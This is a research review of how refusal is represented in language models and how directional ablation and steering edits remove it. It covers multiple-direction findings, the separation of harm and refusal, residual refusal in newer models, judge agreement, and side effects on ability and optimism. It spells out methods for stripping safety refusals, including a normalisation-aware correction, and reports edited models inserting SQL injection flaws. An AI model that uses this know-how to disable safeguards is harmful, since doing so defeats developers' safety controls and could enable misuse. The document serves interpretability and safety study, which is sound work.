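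At such strengths the model refuses nearly everything, which would hide many differences between the directions. At weaker settings, the directions unrelated to safety took effect a little more gradually, with much the same trade-off between justified and unjustified refusals. The one clear exception was the direction from incomplete questions, which had practically no effect on Qwen 7B, leaving its refusal rates at 50% and 47%.

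The differences were larger under ablation. Removing the general safety direction nearly ended safety refusals, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. In a pooled test, removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, while removing most single-category directions reversed far fewer. Removing the general safety direction reversed only 2% to 14% in that test, which is hard to reconcile with its near-complete effect on safety refusals.

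To explain how different directions can do the same thing, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes this as a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct activations while most of its units stay inactive for any given input. It approximates each activation as a sum,

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j,$$

where each $d_j$ is the direction of one feature, $z_j$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant, and nearly all the $z_j$ are zero. People can often guess what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most, and researchers can switch the feature off by setting its $z_j$ to zero.

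The 11 categories shared a small core of refusal features. Each also had features that appeared in only a few categories, such as one for legal disclaimers. For example, if the directions for two categories were (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the first number represents the shared core, their cosine would be 0.5, which is within the range measured in Gemma. Adding either direction would raise the shared core by the same amount.

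*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that removing part of the refusal direction can also change the form of a refusal. Ablating one component at a late layer reduced Gemma 2 9B's formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of its answers became deflections, such as calling the request dangerous or discussing whether it was legal. A test that counts only phrases like "I cannot" as refusals would record these deflections as compliance.

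Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions someone needs to control refusal, whatever the number that exist. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number $t$ at which control stops improving. If $S(k)$ is the share of attempts that change the behaviour and leave the answer coherent when researchers use $k$ directions, then

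$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \ \text{ for } k \ge t.$$

Both conditions must hold for adding the directions and for ablating them. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough for refusals that came from safety training, and more directions added little. Several methods of extracting a direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well, but one method, principal component analysis, failed on Llama. This may be because it first subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, which is the difference in means itself.

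The result was different when the models were instructed to refuse everything, including a question comparing nuclear fission and fusion. Even five directions computed from these refusals did not reliably control them. Ablating the five directions had little effect on Llama's refusals and made Qwen's answers incoherent. The direction computed from safety refusals barely affected instructed refusals either.

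This shows that a model can follow an instruction to decline without relying on the usual direction, which may help explain why the Llama-2 models resumed refusing when they had a system prompt. It doesn't fully explain it, because Llama-2's prompt asked the model to decline only harmful content, and Wang, Miehling and colleagues could still suppress refusals with one direction under that type of instruction. Their failure with instructed refusals may also be partly due to their method. They extracted those directions from the ends of finished answers, long after the model had decided to refuse, and a search like that of Wollschläger and colleagues might have found better ones.

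The evidence for a single refusal direction is therefore mostly compatible with the evidence for several. Many directions can influence refusal, and different reasons for refusing produce different activation patterns, but removing one well-chosen direction is often enough to stop safety refusals in models of this size. The phrase "the refusal direction" is misleading if it suggests that only one exists or that all refusals depend on it.

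### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues could not tell whether their direction represented refusal, harm or something else. To investigate this, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the model's internal representations at two tokens: the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token before the answer. The model has processed the whole instruction at both tokens. But the researchers had noticed that models refused much less often when the template tokens after the instruction were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

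The researchers sorted instructions by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted formed separate clusters in activation space. The researchers then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model had accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it had refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last template token, the pattern was reversed. The activations thus reflected whether the instruction was harmful at the first position, and whether the model would refuse it at the second.

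Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the two clusters at the last instruction token. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers used a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers. After each instruction, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their slides illustrate the outcomes with two instructions.

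| Instruction | Unsteered answer | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the refusal direction favoured "No" in both rows, even for the bomb. If the direction represented harm, it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The experiment is good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement, because "No" is both a typical word of refusal and the wrong answer about the bomb. A reader of the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, similarly objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may simply make the model produce words of refusal, and that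 its name mainly describes its effect.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the steering part of this test with mixed results. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reversed 23% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but none in a stricter version of the test that compared the direction with random ones of equal size.

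The separation between harmfulness and refusal is also visible when models stop refusing for other reasons. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. Some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. The researchers used the harmfulness signal to build a detector. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it correctly classified 75% of the prompts for Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Meta's detector Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and describes a training method that ties them together.

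### How recognising harm leads to refusal

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, one might cause the other. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they started with features whose directions resembled the refusal direction and kept those that most influenced the start of the answer. They called the features that appeared in every category "refusal features" (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the rest "harm features".

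Pushing the harm features below zero reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to a random set with 100 times as many features reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The probability that the answer would begin with "I", as refusals usually do, also fell much more than with the random set. These results fit a sequence in which features for particular harms activate first and then trigger a more general refusal signal.

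Successfully disguising a request reduced the activity of the refusal features more than that of the harm features. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active than for a plainly worded version of the same request, and the harm features were 10% less active. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% and 49%, so the disguise also hid much of the harm.

This method would label a feature that responded to harm in general as a refusal feature, because it would appear in every category, so the names of the two sets may not be accurate. Yeo and colleagues also used autoencoders trained on base models, and they acknowledge that some features had no obvious connection to harm or refusal.

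*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested the same sequence by ablation. The researchers removed a harm direction at a single layer in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B, and tested them on 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refuse. Refusals fell from about 94% to about 60%. Recognising harm therefore contributes to refusal, but many refusals remained, either because ablating one layer wasn't enough to remove the signal or because refusal has other causes.

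The harm signal seems to form before the refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson computed the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests in OLMo 3 7B before post-training, and its cosine with the finished model's refusal direction was only 0.155. Directions that represent moral content changed much less, with a cosine of 0.757 between the versions from before and after post-training. An exploratory post, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, reports that harmfulness directions taken from late in the first phase of training already steer the finished model modestly. Safety training seems to have built most of OLMo 3's refusal direction anew, whereas Arditi and colleagues had concluded that such training probably reuses an existing direction.

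### What remains after the edit

These experiments suggest that refusal ablation largely preserves a model's representation of whether a request is harmful, but changes how that representation affects its response. The geometry is consistent with this. If the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine of 0.1, removing the refusal direction leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.1^2}$, or about 99.5%, of the harmfulness direction's length. But even perpendicular directions can affect each other in later layers, and most of the experiments used steered, fine-tuned or jailbroken models instead of ablated ones.

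Reblitz-Richardson tested ablated models directly, before and after a weight edit based on a single direction.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Moral judgement accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 75% → 60.4% |

After the edit, a probe could still identify moral content with 100% accuracy in all three models. The judgement test is more informative because the models had to choose an answer in each of 48 moral scenarios. OLMo and Qwen did about as well after the edit as they did with a random direction of the same size removed. Llama did much worse after the edit than with random directions removed, when its accuracy was about 75%. Even at half strength, the edit lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points, although the model still refused 90% of harmful requests.

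Another experiment may explain why Llama was different. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests, such as one about embezzling from an employer and one about keeping honest records, and swapped their activations along a limited number of directions associated with moral content. The table shows the effect of each swap in OLMo 3 as a share of the effect of swapping the full activations.

| Moral directions swapped | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
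|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the moral judgement signal | 5% | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| Effect on the refusal signal | 3% | 27% | 22% | 24% |

Swapping more than three directions moved the judgement signal further but had no additional effect on refusal. About three quarters of what determines refusal in OLMo thus lies outside these moral directions, so an edit can remove refusal without disturbing them much. In Llama, a comparable swap had almost equal effects on refusal (85%) and judgement (79%), so removing its refusal direction may also remove some of its moral judgement. The OLMo comparison used only 42 pairs of requests, and the overall gap between the two signals could be due to chance.

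Judging moral scenarios also differs somewhat from recognising harmful requests. Someone could correctly judge that returning extra change is honest and still miss the danger in a chemistry question. None of these studies tested ablated models with the harm question devised by Zhao and colleagues, which would show more directly whether the models still recognise harmful requests. The claim that the edit leaves the model's judgement intact is well supported for OLMo, fairly well supported for Qwen, and doubtful for Llama.

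### Refusal in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and each word of it becomes input for the words that follow. A refusal can therefore depend on the text the model has already written as well as on the activations that the request produced. Yang, Meier and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Direction*, 2026) separated these two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They gave the model 100 harmful requests that it normally refused and steered it away from refusal by subtracting its difference-in-means vector.

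| Chain of thought | Steering during the final answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original, kept fixed | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Written anew under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Written under steering, then reused | No | 48% |

The model's original reasoning, written before any steering, made steering less effective. Steering succeeded on 70% of requests without this reasoning but only 39% with it, or 43% when the steering direction came from the end of the reasoning. Reasoning written under steering led the model to comply with 48% of requests even after the researchers stopped steering.

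The fourth row is the closest comparison for someone who edits a model's weights, because the edit is active both while the model reasons and while it answers. A refusal that survives because the reasoning was written beforehand is mostly a product of the experiment. The experiment covered one model and used steering instead of ablation. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning tended to include ethical arguments and the steered reasoning tended to omit them, but they did not test whether those arguments caused the refusals.

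Results from GPT-OSS-20B are better evidence that a reasoning model can still refuse after one direction is removed. Reblitz-Richardson ablated a direction taken from the end of the prompt, which reversed only 4% of the model's refusals. Ablating a direction from the last token of the reasoning reversed none. Ablating a third, averaged over the whole chain of thought, removed 88% of refusals, but only by making the answers incoherent. In a separate test, Reblitz-Richardson wrote the opening of the model's reasoning. The model refused all seven harmless requests when the opening described them as harmful, and complied with six of ten harmful requests when the opening described them as harmless. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that in this model, refusal is not yet determined when the reasoning begins.

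## Tests of whether edited models refuse less and can do more

Most of the experiments so far counted refusals, which doesn't measure whether a model did what it was asked. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked code-writing models to insert a known security flaw into a safe program. When the smallest model didn't refuse, it sometimes only added a comment, sometimes tried but changed the wrong part of the program, and sometimes inserted the flaw correctly. A test that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would treat all three answers alike.

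An answer with no refusal phrase may still fail to comply with the request, and an answer that complies may be incorrect. Even a correct answer doesn't show that an edit gave the model a new ability, because the original model may have been able to do the task but refused.

A test can also record a refusal when a model stopped for some other reason. An agent, which is a model that runs commands on a computer over many steps, may stop because a file is missing or a connection fails. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) compares security agents before and after editing, and does not treat such failures, or an early finish, as evidence of refusal.

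Correctness is the hardest part to check, because testing an answer such as a bomb recipe is dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. Jailbreak prompts got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. These prompts surround the question with extra text that may distract the model, so the loss could be smaller when the model is edited and the question is left unchanged.

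### Do newer models keep more refusal?

The developer of ARA, the edit fitted by optimisation, has said that direction-based edits easily remove refusal from older models but often fail on the latest ones. Because he had built an alternative to those edits, his claim needed an independent test. Young published one in November 2026, using an older and a newer release from each of four families of open-weight models, plus a pair of smaller Qwen models. The newer releases came out 9 to 23 months after the older ones.

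Young edited each model with three or four direction-based methods and with ARA. An automated search tried many versions of each edit, with the same nominal budget for every model. Young then used a fixed rule to choose the version with the fewest refusals on a set of practice requests, excluding versions that changed the model's answers to harmless requests too much.

He gave the chosen versions 972 other harmful requests: 772 from four public collections and 200, all for malicious code, from a collection he had compiled. WildGuard, a model built to detect refusals and harmful content, labelled the answers. The share labelled as refusals, called the residual refusal, averaged 80% in the ten unedited models and 32% in the 42 edited ones.

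The table gives the newer release's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points. The third column averages the direction-based methods.

| Older → newer release | Before editing | After direction-based edits | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
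| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusal became harder to remove in some cases but not all. The OLMo results fit the developer's claim best. The two OLMo models refused almost equally often before editing (83% and 84%), but after direction-based edits, refusal rates averaged 21% in the older model and 58% in the newer one. After ARA, however, the newer model refused slightly less often than the older one.

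In the Mistral pair, by contrast, the newer model lost more refusal. Its refusal rate started at 74%, against 56% for the older model, and direction-based edits brought both down to about the same level. In the two Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more than the older one by about the same margin before and after direction-based edits. Someone who tested only the edited Qwen models could wrongly conclude that the newer ones were harder to edit, when they had refused more to begin with.

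### How much depends on the run and the requests

The search makes random choices, so running it again can produce a different edit. Young repeated it only for the small Qwen pair. Residual refusal changed in all ten repeats, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. After ARA, the newer small model refused 14.2 points more than the older one in the first run, but the difference was zero in the second.

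From these repeats Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for one edited model. A difference between two models contains the variation of both, so its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{2} \times 9.2 \approx 13 \text{ points}.$$

By this estimate, luck in the search is an unlikely explanation only for differences of more than about 26 points, or two standard deviations. The four larger pairs gave 16 differences, one for each pair and method, and only five were that large.

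The estimate assumes that larger models vary as much between runs as small ones. Young could not check this because he had only one run of each larger model. He then tried assuming instead that results vary less when refusal is close to 0% or 100%. Of the pair results in the table, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits was larger than the estimated variation under both assumptions.

The difference between the models also depended on the requests. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than Gemma 2's on the malicious-code requests but 6.8 points lower on the public ones. The +4.7 in the table is an average of these two results. One of the direction-based edits did not reduce Gemma 4's refusals at all.

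Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, found similar variety in a wider set of models. They work for a security company and wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. They applied one fixed direction-based procedure to 24 open models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion weights. Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7 barely changed, while Phi-4-mini and Llama Maverick lost refusals on every subject. Size did not predict the outcome, but the type of safety training and the model's architecture were better predictors. A procedure adapted to each model might still work where this fixed one did not.

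The researchers' most selective result also depended on which requests they used to test it. After the edit, Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, refused 7% of the cybersecurity requests in their own collection, down from 100%, but still refused 51% of the cybercrime requests from public collections, down from 88%.

How much refusal remains also depends on how hard someone tries to remove it. Young tested eight edited models that other people had published, and four refused less than his best version of the same original model. One edited Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the harmful requests, against 14.0% for his best version, and its average score on ability tests stayed within a point of the original's. His own versions came from a limited search, so a more determined person could remove more refusal than his figures show.

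### The effect of normalisation layers

Part of the resistance may come from an architectural detail unrelated to safety training. Weight orthogonalisation stops each part of a layer from producing output along the refusal direction. But in the older and newer Gemma and OLMo models, that output passes through a normalisation step before it joins the residual stream. This step divides the output by its size, then multiplies each number by its own fixed factor, called a gain.

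In the earlier toy case, the refusal direction was $r$ = (0.6, 0.8) and the edited output was (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of zero. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1. Leaving aside the division, which changes only the length, the output becomes (1.6, −0.6). Its projection is 0.6 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so some of the removed direction has come back. In general, if $u$ is the edited output and $\gamma$ the list of gains, the component that reaches the residual stream along $r$ is

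$$\frac{(\gamma \odot r) \cdot u}{\text{rms}(u)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching numbers and $\text{rms}(u)$ is the overall size of $u$. This is zero for every edited output only if the gains are equal.

Young made a version of one direction-based edit that allows for the gains and compared it with the ordinary version.

| Model | Change in refusal with the corrected edit, in points |
|---|---|
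| Gemma-2-27B | −4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −19.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −3.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −7.5 |

The correction removed more refusal from the newer model of each pair, so normalisation probably contributed to the differences between generations. But it explains little of the OLMo result, because with this edit the newer OLMo model kept 61 points more refusal than the older one before the correction and 57 points more after it.

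The corrected edit also damaged two of the models. Average scores on five ability tests fell by 21.4 points for Gemma 4 and 8.1 points for OLMo-2, so some of the lost refusal in Gemma 4 may reflect general damage. Young did not correct the other direction-based edits, so their results may still include the effect of the gains.

The releases differ in many ways besides normalisation. For example, the newer Qwen models use a different mixture of attention layers, and all the pairs differ in their training. Young's comparison can show that a particular newer model kept more refusal after a particular edit, but not that better safety training was the reason.

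### Keyword counts and automatic judges

Hadetskyi and colleagues counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, and the search that chose Young's edits used the same method. If phrase matching miscounts refusals, it can distort both which edit the search chooses and how successful that edit appears. Young cites a developer's comparison in which phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals in every 100 answers, while a language model judge found more than 33. He expected the same kind of undercount.

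To compare phrase matching with WildGuard, he used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Two raters who both call most answers refusals will often agree even if neither reads them. Kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the raters agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

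In the edited models, phrase matching labelled 39.9% of complete answers as refusals and WildGuard labelled 31.5%. By chance, they would both say "refusal" on 0.399 × 0.315 = 12.6% of answers and both say "not a refusal" on 0.601 × 0.685 = 41.2%, so $p_e$ is about 0.54. They actually agreed on 71.7%, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.717 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} = 0.39.$$

Editing the models made the two ways of counting refusals agree less often. Kappa fell from 0.73 in the unedited models. Kappa can fall merely because one label becomes rare, but raw agreement also fell, from about 92% to 72%.

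Over complete answers, phrase matching found more refusals than WildGuard, not fewer as expected, mostly because it counted safety warnings and disclaimers late in long answers that WildGuard labelled as compliance. When Young searched only the first 100 tokens, the averages nearly matched. But the two counts still differed by 7 points in a typical model, with phrase matching higher for some models and lower for others, so someone testing a single model can't rely on the close averages.

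Young's data can't show which count is closer to the truth, because no human labelled the answers. For ordinary models, *SORRY-Bench* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.37 between phrase matching and human labels, and Young gives a kappa of 0.61 for WildGuard. General safety classifiers can also do poorly. Llama Guard 2, which Arditi and colleagues used to score safety separately from refusal, scored 0.41 on the *SORRY-Bench* task.

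A second automatic judge agreed well with WildGuard on Young's edited models, with a kappa of 0.82, though two judges can share the same mistakes. WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which trained the OLMo models partly on prompts from WildGuard's training data. But the second judge measured nearly the same OLMo difference after direction-based edits, 32.3 points compared with 36.9 with WildGuard, so WildGuard's connection to OLMo probably doesn't explain that result.

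Judges don't always agree this well. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which did not test edited models, used three safety classifiers to check answers that models wrote with the help of retrieved documents. On average, the classifiers flagged similar shares of the answers, from 14% to 20%, but they often flagged different answers, and the kappas between pairs of classifiers ranged from 0.47 to 0.66.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two human raters labeled edited models' answers without knowing which model or edit had produced them. Llama Guard 3's labels closely matched the labels both raters agreed on, with a kappa of 0.90 on 97 answers. All five of its errors were answers it labeled compliant but both raters judged safe.

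The judge made a much larger error on answers from RWKV-6, a model built differently from most chat models, after the researchers removed a random direction as a control. It put compliance at 32.3%, while the raters found compliance in about 6% of the 17 answers they read. Automatic judging may therefore make an edit that only disturbs a model look like one that removes refusal.

### Willingness and ability

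Even a correct count of refusals does not measure what the model does instead. In Young's four larger pairs, another classifier judged 75% of the answers that WildGuard did not call refusals to be harmful, while the rest neither refused nor gave the harmful content. About two thirds of the non-refusals across all his edited models were cut off by a length limit, and neither classifier checked whether the instructions would work.

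Carleo and colleagues could check correctness because their request had a definite result. They wanted flawed programs for training software that detects security flaws. They chose SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into, for example, a login form. Before and after ablation, they asked three sizes of one Qwen coding model to add this flaw to 70 safe programs, with three attempts per program. Three automatic checkers examined the results, and two of the researchers read every program that a checker flagged.

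| Model size and type of program | Refused, before → after | Inserted the flaw, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, longer web applications | 0% → 1.7% | 31.7% → 25.0% |
| 3 billion weights, short programs | 6.7% → 0% | 50.0% → 48.0% |
| 7 billion weights, longer web applications | 73.3% → 0% | 21.7% → 90.0% |
| 7 billion weights, short programs | 4.7% → 0% | 94.0% → 89.3% |
| 14 billion weights, longer web applications | 100% → 0% | 0% → 88.3% |
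| 14 billion weights, short programs | 100% → 0% | 0% → 96.7% |

The largest model's success rate rose from zero to about nine in ten after the edit, mostly because it stopped refusing to use an ability it already had. The middle model's results on the longer programs support this interpretation. Before the edit, it inserted the flaw in about 81% of the cases where it did not refuse. Afterward, it attempted every program and succeeded in 90%.

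The smallest model rarely refused even before the edit. It failed about as often after the edit as before, with differences no larger than the variation between runs. Ablation could make a model attempt the task, but it did not make the smallest model more capable of doing it.

The near-zero refusal rates were partly a result of how Carleo and colleagues selected the edited models. They rejected and re-edited any model that still refused more than 5% of a separate set of harmful requests, or whose code had become incoherent. Their study therefore shows that an edit can remove refusal and preserve this ability, but not how often edits do so. They also had no tests of whether the flawed programs otherwise worked, and they tried only one kind of flaw in one family of models.

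David and Gervais found a much less favourable trade-off. They gave three Qwen models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and ten harmful requests. Removing one refusal direction raised the average score on the security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of answers that complied with the harmful requests rose from 3 to 14 out of 30.

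The security score could not have risen much, because the unedited models refused only 17% of these tasks. The edit lowered that to 11%, so even full marks on every newly attempted task would have raised the average by only 0.06. Most of the models' errors came from not knowing the answer, which removing refusal couldn't fix.

In a control test, removing a random direction also lowered refusals on the security tasks to 11% and gave a score of 0.47, but unsafe compliance stayed at 0.10. Removing the refusal direction therefore had a distinct effect only on the harmful requests.

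The small gain in the security score is uncertain. The model with 3 billion weights improved from 0.39 to 0.54 and the one with 1.5 billion from 0.53 to 0.59, so the average implies that the smallest model got worse. In a pilot with fewer tasks, all three models' scores fell by 0.08 to 0.12. "Unsafe compliance" is also a rough measure, because it counts answers that did not refuse and were worded as instructions, whether or not the instructions were any good.

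Low-rank adapters trained on sample answers from 240 legitimate security examples raised the average score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. The models may have gained new ability, but the scoring rules gave credit for expected content, so the models may instead have learned from the examples what a high-scoring answer contains. In a small test where the repaired code had to run correctly, the trained model passed two of four tasks, and the original and ablated models each passed one.

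### When the original model is already capable

Removing refusal is not much use when a small model can't do the task anyway. It matters when the model is capable, because refusal is then the only thing in the model that keeps the user from the answer. Carleo and colleagues' largest model refused every request to insert the flaw, but after one edit it succeeded in about nine cases out of ten. David and Gervais tested no model above 3 billion weights, so their small gain is weak evidence of what someone could get from a much stronger model.

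Edited models also usually keep their abilities. Across Young's 42 edited models, average scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that 24 models lost at most 2.8 points on MMLU. These tests can miss other changes, such as the more optimistic decisions that *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found in edited models.

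Inserting a familiar flaw is an easy test of capability, however, because the request named the flaw and described how to create it. A long attack or a laboratory procedure requires many correct steps, and a model that never refuses can still get one wrong. To judge how dangerous an edited model would be, a developer needs to know how well the original performs tasks of that difficulty, which its refusal rate does not measure. The developer can test the original on comparable harmless tasks, or privately edit a copy and test it on the dangerous ones.

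## Tests for side effects outside refusal

People who remove a model's refusals usually want to change nothing else, and results on standard benchmarks suggest that they can come close. For example, Arditi and colleagues found that MMLU scores changed little after the edit.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models to translate and summarise legal texts, but models sometimes refuse because the texts describe sexual and violent crimes. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 passages from the court's public rulings into 5,200 translation and summarisation requests. Ablating refusal in Llama 3.3 70B cut its refusal rate from 6.8% to zero. Its MMLU score fell by 0.7 points, and its score on an instruction-following test rose by 0.5. Automatic judges rated the edited model's translations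 at most 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale.

The edit doesn't seem to make models refuse harmless requests either. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), such refusals were rare before and after the edit.

The only clear loss in the court study was on TruthfulQA, where the score fell by 7.1 points. All 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited also lost points on this test, so the drop is unlikely to be specific to one model.

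### Mathematics and the strength of the edit

Young's 2025 comparison found much larger losses in some cases. He applied several publicly available tools to the same models and tested the edited models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One tool searches through many versions of the edit, while two others compute it in a single pass.

| Model | Original score | Change with search tool | Change with first single-pass tool | Change with second single-pass tool |
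|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58% | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52% | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89% | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

Yi-1.5-9B had both the largest gain (+1.51 points) and the largest loss (−18.81 points). The gain may be chance, since it is about the size of the test's standard error, but the loss is far too large for that. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may rely on some of the same parts of the model. If so, it is odd that two of the three tools hardly affected Yi's mathematical performance.

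The single-pass tools may have done less damage because they removed less refusal. Young reported remaining refusals only for the search tool, so his data can't rule this out. He also ran each edit once, and only these three models had a score from before the edit.

Stronger edits appear to reduce performance more. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) describes edits to a version of GPT-OSS-20B tuned for military work. Performance fell by 1% to 4% when the researchers raised the share of requests the model answered to the level of the best general-purpose models. When they raised that share to 93%, performance fell by 14% on military tasks and 5.6% on general ones.

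Across different models, however, more disturbance doesn't mean fewer refusals. Young measured how far the search tool's edits shifted the model's probabilities for the first token of its answers to harmless prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability that the original model gives token $i$, and $Q(i)$ is the edited model's. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities. If the original gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the edited model gives them 50% each, it is 0.37. DeepSeek-7B had a divergence of 0.043 and still refused 16 of 100 harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B had a divergence of 1.646 and refused 42. Across eight models, those with higher divergence also tended to refuse more harmful requests.

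### Stock decisions that never involved a refusal

Benchmark questions with right answers can reveal a lost ability, but not a change in how optimistic or agreeable a model is. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, by independent researcher Aleksander Fafuła, tests for such a change using a task that gives the models no reason to refuse.

Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund in which language models analyse companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and debate them before another model decides. He saved the analyses and debates for 60 stocks over 18 weeks and gave the same material to Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 30B and an edited version of each. Both edited versions came from one publisher. Each model bet five times per stock per week on whether the price would rise or fall, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models. Each decision included a time horizon, a confidence from 0 to 1 and one sentence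 arguing against it.

Weekly price moves are nearly random, so a steady difference between two models reflects their inclinations rather than skill. Neither of the two original models refused in any of their 10,800 decisions.

| Edited model compared with original | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
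| Length of the sentence against its own decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty per 100 words of that sentence | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Decisions with a one-week horizon | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

Decisions made in the same week share the same market news, so Fafuła counted each of the 18 weeks, rather than each of the 21,600 decisions, as one independent observation. The 95% intervals for the increase in optimism were still well above zero, at 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 points for Qwen.

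The market's rise during most of the period can't explain the difference in optimism, because the original and edited models read identical material. The edited models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. General damage is an unlikely explanation too, because every model gave all its answers in the required format and usually made the same bet when asked again. Their optimism didn't make the edited models more skilled, since edited Gemma did better than the original when large Polish stocks rose and worse when they fell.

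Stated confidence fell in Gemma and rose in the other model. Fafuła takes this as evidence against the idea that the edit simply lets a model speak more freely, which should have raised confidence in both. Gemma's average fell by less than 0.01, which makes the contrast less striking, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%.

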